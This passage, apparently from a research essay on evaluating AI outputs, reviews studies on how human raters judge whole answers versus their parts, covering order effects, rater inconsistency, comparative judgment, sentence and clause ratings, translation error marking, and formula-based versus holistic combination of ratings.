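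If an AI system adds a minor but correct tip to an excellent answer, a sum of step ratings would reward the tip, but a holistic rater might mark the answer down, much as people valued a dinnerware set less when it included extra pieces, some of them broken. However, readers can't discard a weak sentence as easily as a broken saucer, because they have to read it first, and it may distract them from the advice that matters. Some of the lower rating may therefore be deserved, and the dinnerware result doesn't show how much.

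### The order of the parts

Solomon Asch reported one of the best-known order effects in *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). He read one group a list of a person's traits, "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and read another group the same list in reverse order. When the good traits came first, 56% thought the person was sociable, compared with 27% when the bad traits came first. Psychologists call extra weight on early items primacy and extra weight on late items recency.

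Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a model of when each occurs. A person starts with an opinion, which is a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts it as each item arrives:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,\big(s(x_k) - R\big)$$

Here S<sub>k</sub> is the opinion after k items, s(x<sub>k</sub>) is the strength of item k, R is the reference point for judging that item, and w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of the adjustment. In some tasks, each item counts for or against a claim, so R is 0, s(x<sub>k</sub>) runs from −1 to 1, and people add. In others, people compare each item with their current opinion, so R is S<sub>k−1</sub> and they average. In that case, someone whose opinion of an answer is 0.8 will lower it after reading a sentence with a strength of 0.6, as the buyers did with the free song.

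The weight also depends on the current opinion. For an item that lowers the opinion, w<sub>k</sub> = αS<sub>k−1</sub>, and for one that raises it, w<sub>k</sub> = β(1 − S<sub>k−1</sub>), where α and β measure how sensitive the person is to bad and good items. The same bad item therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one. Suppose people add, α and β are both 1, and the opinion starts at 0.5. A good item of strength 0.6 raises it to 0.8, and a bad item of strength −0.6 then lowers it to 0.32. In the opposite order, the opinion falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The later item has more effect in both orders, whereas the two would cancel in a plain sum. If both items are good, their order makes no difference.

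This recency appears when people report their opinion after every item. When people respond only once, after a short series of simple items, Hogarth and Einhorn propose that they form a first impression from the early items and make a single adjustment for the rest. If the adjustment is too small, the early items dominate, as Asch found. With complex items, people tend to revise their opinion as they go even when asked for it only at the end, so the model predicts recency under both procedures. It predicts primacy for long series, because people tire or settle on a view.

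An AI system's long solution to a hard problem is also complex, so the model gives no clear prediction for it. The recency result doesn't count against adding up step ratings either. In Hogarth and Einhorn's step-by-step procedure, people report a revised opinion of the whole, whereas a step rating concerns only that step. If each rating is independent of what came before, the order of the steps doesn't affect the total.

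### What raters of AI outputs reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied how people give overall ratings to text from language models. One group of crowdworkers rated outputs such as news summaries and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same outputs for ten types of error. A regression then estimated how much each type lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the information in the request lowered it much less. Raters may tolerate factual errors, or they may not notice them.

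A second experiment suggests that they often don't notice. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups flagged these shares of outputs:

| Hidden instruction | Flagged by crowdworkers | Flagged by the researchers |
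|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only 300 outputs across five kinds of instruction, so the differences within their own column are uncertain. But they found eleven times as many errors in the assertive outputs as the crowdworkers did, a gap too large to be sampling error. Pay may explain part of the gap. Crowdworkers received £0.60 to check a pair of outputs, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. That left little time to look up facts, which their instructions told them to do.

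Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). On its own, this could mean that better answers are more assertive. The missed errors are more worrying, because a reward model trained on such judgments would learn to reward confident mistakes.

Asking about a specific error doesn't remove the bias, since the crowdworkers in the table showed it while answering a specific question about facts. Hosking and colleagues also mixed in outputs that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, which looks like a halo effect. Still, when people had just looked for specific errors, their overall scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. A developer could therefore have raters check the parts before they judge the whole.

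The evidence on length is mixed. In the same data, overall scores rose with length until outputs became repetitive. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. It added length and formatting to a Bradley-Terry model and found that length had the largest effect of these features. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so adjusting for length can remove deserved credit along with the bias. By contrast, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses. But it capped responses at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room for lengths to differ.

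### Do people give the same verdict twice?

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether people's scores match their choices. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. They converted the scores into choices by treating the higher-scored response as the preferred one. These converted choices disagreed with the direct choices in 59.4% of 500 comparisons. The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its tables show that this figure belongs to GPT-3.5, a language model that did the same task.

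Most of this disagreement involves ties. In 45% of comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The methods gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of comparisons. When both gave a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's choice and the verdict of three others, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". Scoring the converted ratings against the choices in the same way gives 63%. Changing the question's format therefore altered verdicts about as much as changing the rater did, so the 59.4% may reflect general noise more than a conflict between scores and choices.

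The format people used to judge responses affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

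Choices can also conflict with one another. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes, citing research on machine translation, that choices between pairs often fail to produce a consistent order. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce such a cycle. But if three outputs are equally good and people choose at random, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Cycles among outputs of similar quality are therefore weak evidence that people's preferences are incoherent.

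Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the more radical argument that many ratings express no stable preference at all. They looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

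Ghafouri and colleagues found a pattern in raters' inconsistency, so it may not average out over many raters as random inconsistency would. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could produce some of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing the most inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

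Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters are careless, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and type of content. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for contested values and for outputs with little to judge, such as a greeting. Splitting these outputs into steps wouldn't help, because a rater with no view on the whole may have none on the parts either. Splitting is more promising when the steps raise questions of fact, such as the right dose of a medicine.

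### Reliable comparisons of whole works

Researchers in education have shown that choices between whole works can produce very reliable scores. In comparative judgment, teachers repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of pupils' work, without awarding marks for separate features. A statistical model then places all the pieces on one scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the original model in 1927, and many systems now use the Bradley-Terry formula. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covers 49 such assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Since each comparison involves two pieces, 100 essays need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70.

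Scores can be this reliable even when individual judges often disagree, provided that the judges' errors are independent and there are enough comparisons. If one essay is a single Bradley-Terry point better than another, each judge picks the better essay 73% of the time, and two independent judges agree only 61% of the time, close to the figure for Bansal's raters. Yet the majority of eleven such judges would be right 95% of the time.

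Comparison also removes some biases that affect separate ratings. A strict teacher and a lenient one may give the same essay different marks but still agree on which of two essays is better. Teachers can also reward a good overall argument without having to score each paragraph's contribution to it.

Some of the highest published reliabilities should be adjusted downward. Adaptive systems save effort by pairing works that earlier choices placed close together, but Tom Bramley (2015) used simulations in *Investigating the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* to show that this pairing inflates the usual reliability statistic. Randomly dividing the judges into two groups and correlating the two groups' scores is a safer method.

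Raters of AI outputs usually have a harder task than these teachers, because they often compare two answers from the same model that may be almost equally good, while essays by different pupils vary widely. Raters therefore need more comparisons to reach the same reliability, but extra comparisons don't remove a bias they all share, such as trust in an assertive tone.

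## How rater agreement changes when outputs are judged in parts

Comparative judgment produces reliable scores by collecting many verdicts on each whole work. Asking raters about smaller parts can also increase their agreement, more so for qualities such as factual accuracy than for qualities such as relevance. But raters may agree on a part either because it is easy to judge correctly or because the question leads them all to overlook a fault.

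### Clauses in long summaries

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. People wrote some of the summaries and language models wrote the rest. The average length was a little over 200 words. Raters judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports the summary. Some scored each summary as a whole, on a 100-point scale for the stories and a five-point scale for the articles. Others saw one highlighted clause at a time and answered yes or no to whether the source supported it. A summary's score was then the share of its clauses judged to be supported. Three people rated each summary under each method.

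On a common 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters was 18.5 when they scored story summaries as a whole and 6.8 when they scored them clause by clause. For article summaries, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. When the models could not copy long phrases from the article, which makes summaries harder to check, it fell only from 11.7 to 9.3.

The clause ratings in Krishna and colleagues' study were less noisy relative to the differences between summaries. The researchers repeatedly resampled the raters and recalculated how strongly the human scores correlated with automatic measures of summary quality. For the articles, the uncertainty in these correlations averaged 0.15 with clause ratings and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. If averaging had only shrunk the real differences as much as the noise, as in Cho's experiment with job ratings, the uncertainty would not have fallen, because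 shrinking every score by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged.

Scoring by clause probably removed some of the noise caused by differences in raters' strictness. One rater may give an output 70 out of 100 overall where a stricter rater gives it 50, but a clause score of 70 always means that the rater found support for 70% of the clauses. Removing this noise matters less to a developer who only compares outputs rated by the same person.

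We can also roughly estimate r, the correlation between a rater's errors on different parts. All three raters agreed on 82% of the story clauses, which implies a standard deviation between raters of about 24 points per clause. If a summary has about 23 clauses and the errors are independent, the average should have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The observed standard deviation was 6.8 points, which implies that r is about 0.03, or perhaps 0.1, since a standard deviation from only three raters tends to be too low. Either value favors summed ratings, although the estimate leaves out any mistake that all three raters share.

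Krishna and colleagues tested accuracy directly, but only for clauses. They planted errors in 50 clauses by swapping names or adding negations, and left another 50 unchanged. Raters classified 93% correctly, with a kappa of 0.71. Nobody judged whole summaries containing the same errors, so we can't tell whether clause raters were more accurate as well as more consistent. The choice of rater affected both accuracy and agreement. In a similar test, crowdworkers were right 62% of the time with a kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time with a kappa of 0.71.

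To save time, raters could judge only a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses, though the paper's abstract gives only the higher figure. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.89 means about 94% of pairs kept their order. Some of this correlation is automatic because the half-ratings are part of the full ratings, and the correlation does not measure accuracy. The standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%, close to the 41% expected from halving the number of independent ratings.

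### Sentences in medical answers

In *LONGQAEVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit extends beyond faithfulness. They used 100 questions from real patients, each with one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians worked in two groups of three, so three rated each of the 300 answers. They rated correctness (whether the answer matches current medical knowledge), relevance (whether it addresses the question) and safety (whether it explains the risks).

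Each physician alternated between rating whole answers and rating up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, with each sentence highlighted in the full answer. Both designs used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", which Bologna and colleagues reduced to three points. They measured agreement on each sentence, and also combined the sentence ratings into a pass or fail for the whole answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, and passed on relevance or safety if at least one sentence was good enough.

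| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence | Sentences combined into pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Safety | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Agreement was measured with Randolph's kappa. Raters agreed more on correctness and much less on relevance when they judged individual sentences than when they judged whole outputs. Agreement on safety was low under both designs, and most of the apparent gain disappeared when the sentence ratings were converted to a pass or fail.

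The definitions help explain the result for relevance. A relevant answer had to address all the concerns in the question, which a single sentence of a good answer rarely does. One physician might mark a sentence down for being incomplete, while another might give it credit for addressing some of the concerns. Safety has the same problem, since a safe answer had to describe all the potential consequences.

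Sentence ratings took physicians 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for a whole-answer rating. Physicians found sentence ratings harder but were no more confident in them. Bologna and colleagues suggest rating only three sentences per answer, which would take about as long as a whole-answer rating if time falls in proportion to the number of sentences. In their data, ratings from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings from six. For correctness and safety, the three-sentence ratings also varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did. The time saved would probably be smaller than this estimate, because physicians still have to read the rest of the answer.

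Sampling is also risky when a single error matters a lot. Three sentences chosen at random from the seven-sentence fever answer would include the wrong dose only 43% of the time. In the other 57% of samples, every physician could agree that all the sentences were correct. Krishna and colleagues warn of a similar risk with summaries that have very few errors.

### When almost every sentence is correct

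Randolph's kappa corrects for chance by assuming that random raters would use every label equally often. If P is the observed agreement and there are q labels, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/q}{1 - 1/q}$$

With two labels, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 50%, even if 97% of sentences are correct. Two raters who each labeled a random 97% of sentences correct would agree 94% of the time and have a Randolph's kappa of 0.88. The kappa in the obstetricians' example would be zero, because it calculates chance agreement from how often the raters actually used each label.

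Agreement on correctness may have been higher for sentences mainly because the physicians marked almost all of them correct. The average correctness scores from sentence ratings were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians' answers. If these scores are shares of favourable ratings, random labels in those proportions would produce a Randolph's kappa of about 0.87, close to the observed pass-or-fail kappa of 0.88. For whole answers, the averages were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.78, and random labels would produce a kappa of about 0.68, compared with the observed 0.74. On this reading, whole-answer ratings exceeded chance by more than sentence ratings did.

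Using the actual label frequencies also has a drawback. If nearly all the sentences are correct, careful raters will agree on nearly all of them but can still have a kappa near zero. Castilho (2021), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, describes an extreme case in which translators all agreed that every document contained at least one error, and kappa penalised them because every rating fell into one category. When nearly all the sentences are correct, neither statistic can show whether raters would notice an error, but a test with planted errors, like Krishna and colleagues', can.

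The problem is smaller for Krishna and colleagues' clause ratings, because the summaries contained many errors. Fleiss' kappa accounts for how often raters actually chose each label. For the stories, Randolph's kappa was 0.76 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.74. For the articles, they were 0.65 and 0.53. The evidence from these ratings that raters agree better on parts is therefore stronger than the evidence from the medical answers.

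Bologna and colleagues also had physicians rate six answers a second time. The physicians gave the same correctness rating 86% of the time when rating individual sentences, compared with 97% when rating whole answers. Six answers are too few to establish a difference, but this result does not support the idea that sentence ratings of correctness are more consistent.

The sources of the answers also ranked differently under the two designs. Physicians' answers ranked last on correctness when raters judged whole answers (0.78) but first when they judged single sentences (0.99). The physicians' answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters mistook length and elaboration for accuracy, and that rating single sentences prevented this.

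Length alone doesn't explain the figures well. GPT-4's answers were 18 tokens longer than the physicians' and scored 0.14 higher, while Llama's were 46 tokens longer than GPT-4's and scored only 0.01 higher. Style could explain the gap, or raters may have counted incomplete answers as partly incorrect. A team of doctors prepared the physicians' answers, so 0.99 is the more plausible score for their factual accuracy. But the study had no independent record of which answers contained errors, so it can't show whether the sentence ratings were more accurate.

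### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation researchers have compared these methods on a larger scale. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater marks each error in a translation and labels its type and severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators do this for ten translations each of English and Chinese news texts. A major error carried a penalty of 5 points, and most minor errors carried a penalty of 1. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of systems stable with telling the systems apart, neither of which measures how much worse a major error is than a minor one.

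Other professionals gave each segment, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, an overall score from 0 to 6. Their average scores ranked the ten translations almost exactly as the error marks did. For English to German, two neighbouring systems swapped places, and for Chinese to English, two systems tied. Crowdworkers using the same scale ranked the translations quite differently, placing one human translation from Chinese seventh out of ten, while both groups of professionals placed it second. Expertise therefore affected the rankings far more than the choice between marking errors and scoring the whole segment.

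The two professional methods agreed much less on individual segments, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5. Agreement at this level matters more for a reward model, which has to rank single outputs and can't average over a thousand of them. Freitag and colleagues treated the error marks as the standard for judging the other methods, so their comparison can't show which method was right when the two disagreed.

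*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest like-for-like comparison. The same three professional translators rated each pair of translations by marking errors in one translation at a time, by marking errors in both side by side, and by choosing the better one. Song and colleagues converted the error scores into choices of the better translation so that all three methods could be compared directly. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance.

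| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Raters agreed no more when they marked errors in each translation separately than when they simply chose between two translations, which Song and colleagues estimate costs about a third less. Agreement was highest when raters marked errors side by side, though the large gain for German rests on only 104 segments. One reason is that raters are inconsistent when they see translations separately. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked it the same way 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. Side-by-side rating therefore removes some noise that a sum of separate step ratings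 would keep. The study had no reference verdicts, so it measured consistency, not accuracy.

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which raters first mark major and minor errors, without labelling their type, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. This took a typical rater 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. Raters also agreed more, with a correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.28. But the agreement comparison is biased towards the new method, because its two groups of raters used the same interface, while the two MQM groups worked in separate projects, and raters in one marked about seven times as many errors per segment as raters in the other.

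Kocmi and colleagues also had the same people repeat the ratings two months later. The new method's scores had a higher linear correlation between sessions (0.40 against 0.19) but a lower Kendall's tau (0.15 against 0.21), so it isn't clear which method ranks segments more consistently. The individual marks were less stable than one might expect from either kind of score. Raters using MQM marked an overlapping stretch of text in both sessions in only 29% of cases. A reward model trained to predict where the errors are would learn from these marks directly, without a total in which raters' inconsistencies could cancel out.

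To test accuracy directly, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words and checked whether raters scored the damaged version lower than the original. Raters using the new method did so 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM, even though they marked the damaged text itself only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM. Raters who give an overall score can lower it for a fault they haven't marked, but a score calculated by formula depends only on the marks.

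The overall scores also matched an earlier, high-quality MQM project better than scores calculated by formula from the same raters' error marks did. Kendall's tau for individual segments was 0.23 for the overall scores and 0.17 for the formula in one group, and 0.25 and 0.24 in the other. The second difference is negligible, but the earlier project also computed its scores from error marks, which should have helped the formula.

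Kocmi and colleagues suggest two reasons why adding up error marks can give misleading scores. One mistake can affect several words, and a rater may mark each of them. Summed penalties also grow with length, so repeating a passage with two major errors doubles its penalty from 10 to 20.

### Sentences out of context

In 2018, a Microsoft team reported that its system for translating Chinese news into English was as good as professional translators, based on crowdworkers' ratings of single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the same system's output with the human translations, both as isolated sentences and as complete articles.

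Raters judged which translation better expressed the meaning of the source. When they compared single sentences, they preferred the human translation 86 times and the machine translation 103 times, a difference that chance could explain. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the human translation 104 times and the machine translation 74 times. In one article, the machine had translated the name of an app in three ways, as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these names can't tell that it is inconsistent with the others.

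Kappa for these judgments was almost the same for sentences (0.14) and articles (0.13). If the professional translations were better, as Läubli and colleagues assume, judging whole articles improved validity without improving agreement. For fluency, where raters saw only the English, kappa rose from 0.13 for sentences to 0.32 for articles, and the preference for the human version also became stronger.

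These raters saw sentences in random order without the surrounding text, which is avoidable. In the second phase of Castilho's project, eight translators scored sentences either in isolation or with the full text available. Kappa for how well sentences conveyed the meaning was slightly higher in isolation, at 0.32 against 0.29 in one set of texts and 0.24 against 0.22 in the other. But translators found it easier to recognise problems with the meaning when they had the full text, rating the ease at 5.3 out of 6, compared with 4.1 in isolation. A developer who picked the design with the higher kappa would have picked the one that made these problems harder to see. *Towards document-level human MT evaluation* (Castilho, 2021) treats the misjudgment of isolated sentences as a separate issue from agreement.

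Scoring a long text as a whole also has problems. In the project's first phase, some kappas for whole documents fell below zero, and translators found the task more tiring than rating sentences. Agreement recovered in the second phase, when they scored each sentence with access to the whole text. Changing how the text is displayed may also help. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level* (2021) found that showing the whole document on one screen raised agreement on document scores and brought those scores closer to the sentence scores, but took raters considerably longer.

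### Faults that belong to no sentence

Context helps raters judge the sentences in an answer, but sentence ratings don't account for what the answer omits. Suppose an answer about fever gives the right dose and sound advice about fluids, but never mentions that a newborn with a fever needs urgent medical care. Every sentence is correct, so raters could agree perfectly and give the answer full marks. The clause scores in Krishna and colleagues' study have the same limitation, because they measure only the faithfulness of what a summary contains. A summary of one true clause would score 100%, however much of the story it left out.

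Translation raters can look for omissions because they have the source text. In Freitag and colleagues' data, omissions made up 9% of the errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and raters classed 61% of these omissions as major. Kocmi and colleagues' method has a special tag for missing content, since there is no text to highlight. Raters of an open-ended answer would need a substitute for the source, such as a list of points that a good answer should cover. Without one, two raters may agree that nothing is missing simply because neither thought of the missing point.

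Whether part of an output is relevant or repetitive depends on the other parts. A sentence explaining how a medicine works may be useful background in one answer and padding in another. Raters who see the full answer can consider this, but two raters can still divide the credit among its parts differently, even if they agree about the answer as a whole. In such cases, low agreement on parts may reflect an unclear question, which averaging more ratings would not fix.

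True statements can also add up to a false account. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from summaries of books and television episodes. They had a language model split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a smooth new summary in the changed order. In one original summary, a man's violence comes before a couple's break-up and the woman's outing with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence, even though each statement about what happened is still true.

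The test used automatic evaluators, not human raters. It measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an evaluator scores a faithful summary above an altered one, so guessing gives 50%. A method that used GPT-4o mini to check each fact separately scored 50.5%, while the same model scored 64.2% when it read the whole summary. Two systems that checked whole sentences, which hold more context than single facts, scored about 56%.

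Reading the whole text helped only modestly. Even GPT-4o mini's score fell to 58.6% when just 5–15% of event pairs were out of order, and the smallest models did no better than guessing. Human raters might do much better, especially if they know the original story. But fact-by-fact checking fails because of its design, so human raters would fail in the same way if they judged each fact in isolation and the score used only those verdicts.

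Adding a rating for the missing relationship can reduce the problem. Zheng and colleagues built an evaluator that checks individual facts and whether events appear in the right order, and it outperformed existing fact-by-fact and sentence-by-sentence methods by more than 8 percentage points. This works when the developer knows which relationship to check. If raters can only mark whether each sentence is true, a rater who notices that a summary blames the wrong person has nowhere to record it.

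## Adding ratings by formula versus combining them in the head

Once people have rated the parts of an output, a fixed formula can combine the ratings, or the raters can weigh the parts in their heads and give an overall judgment. Psychologists call the first method mechanical combination and the second clinical or holistic combination. They have compared the two since at least the 1940s, mainly for predictions about people, such as which applicants will do well in a job.

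The formulas are often very simple. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies. A baby gets 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and the total replaces a general impression of the baby's health.

### Formulas against experts

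In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes, and the formulas did better. Ten years later he knew of only one study that favoured the experts, and another psychologist soon disputed that study. Robyn Dawes tells this history in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) and adds that he could find no study in which experts beat a formula that used the same information.

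Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues estimated that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in only 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

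One study from 1972 is especially relevant to reward models because the same experts judged both the individual features and the overall case. According to Dawes, Hillel Einhorn had doctors examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they had survived, but a regression formula that used the doctors' own codes did predict survival.

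The doctors had therefore noticed useful information that they failed to use in their overall ratings. But the regression had an advantage because its weights were fitted to the survival times. The doctors also rated severity, which may not be quite the same as predicting survival. Einhorn's result doesn't show that a plain sum of the codes would have worked.

### Equal weights

Dawes asked how well a formula predicts an outcome when nobody has fitted its weights to that outcome. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff gave the same students a few years later. Dawes then took each student's test score, earlier grades and a measure of how selective their college had been, rescaled them to have the same spread so that none dominated, and added them up. The sum correlated 0.48 with the later ratings.

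The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. This comparison would prove little by itself, but Dawes found the same pattern in four other datasets. The table shows the correlation between each kind of prediction and the true value.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to each judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
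|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The second column of figures shows how well predictions came out when researchers fitted a linear formula to each judge's predictions and used it in place of the judge. For the random weights, Dawes and a colleague randomized only the sizes and chose the signs so that a higher score on a good feature always raised the prediction. Even these weights did at least as well as the judges in every row.

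Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same numbers tend to be similar. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.3, the two sums correlate at 0.89.

A sum can work even when the true value isn't a sum. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, shape and shade. The effect of size therefore depended on shape and shade, but a plain sum of the three still correlated 0.97 with the true value. According to Dawes, a sum works as long as more of each feature predicts a better outcome, at least approximately, whatever the values of the other features.

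Equal weights work less well when one feature matters far more than the rest. Meijer and colleagues warn that an equally weighted sum of a strong predictor and weak ones can predict worse than the strong one alone. Suppose one predictor correlates 0.5 with the outcome, another correlates 0.1, and the two correlate 0.3 with each other. Their sum correlates only 0.37 with the outcome.

### How large the advantage is

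*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The experts always had at least the information the formula used, and often had more. The first two columns of figures give the average correlation with the outcome. The others convert it into the chance of ranking two randomly chosen people correctly, assuming normally distributed scores.

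| Outcome | Formula | Expert | Right order, formula | Right order, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 65% | 59% |
| Promotion and potential | 0.42 | 0.36 | 64% | 62% |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 | 60% | 55% |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 | 70% | 66% |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 | 66% | 65% |

Many of these formulas had weights fitted to the same people whose outcomes they predicted, which exaggerates their accuracy. Kuncel and colleagues estimated how well the formulas would predict outcomes for new people. Under the strictest correction, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

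Formulas with equal weights avoid this problem because they have no weights to fit. Kuncel and colleagues list eight such comparisons, all from workplaces and some involving the same workers. The formula predicted better in all eight, with correlations 0.07 to 0.17 higher. Several of these formulas included assessors' own ratings of candidates' performance in exercises, so they resemble summed human ratings more closely than formulas built from test scores do. However, in a 1964 study of 38 students that Kuncel and colleagues also list, teaching staff's overall ratings correlated 0.74 with later academic success, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

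### Why people lose information when they combine it

The usual explanation is that people don't always weigh the same information the same way. Suppose a rater scores an answer 5 for accuracy and 1 for clarity. If accuracy gets 70% of the weight, the overall score is 3.8. If the rater is thinking more about clarity and gives accuracy only 30%, the overall score is 2.2, although neither rating has changed.

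Psychologists separate this inconsistency from other errors with the lens model, which Kuncel and colleagues use as their framework. It fits one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the available information and another that predicts the judge's ratings from the same information. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome is then

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

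R<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the outcome and the predictions of its formula, and R<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the predictions of theirs. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when the judge's usual weights are good. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors, and it is positive if the judge departs from the usual weights for good reasons.

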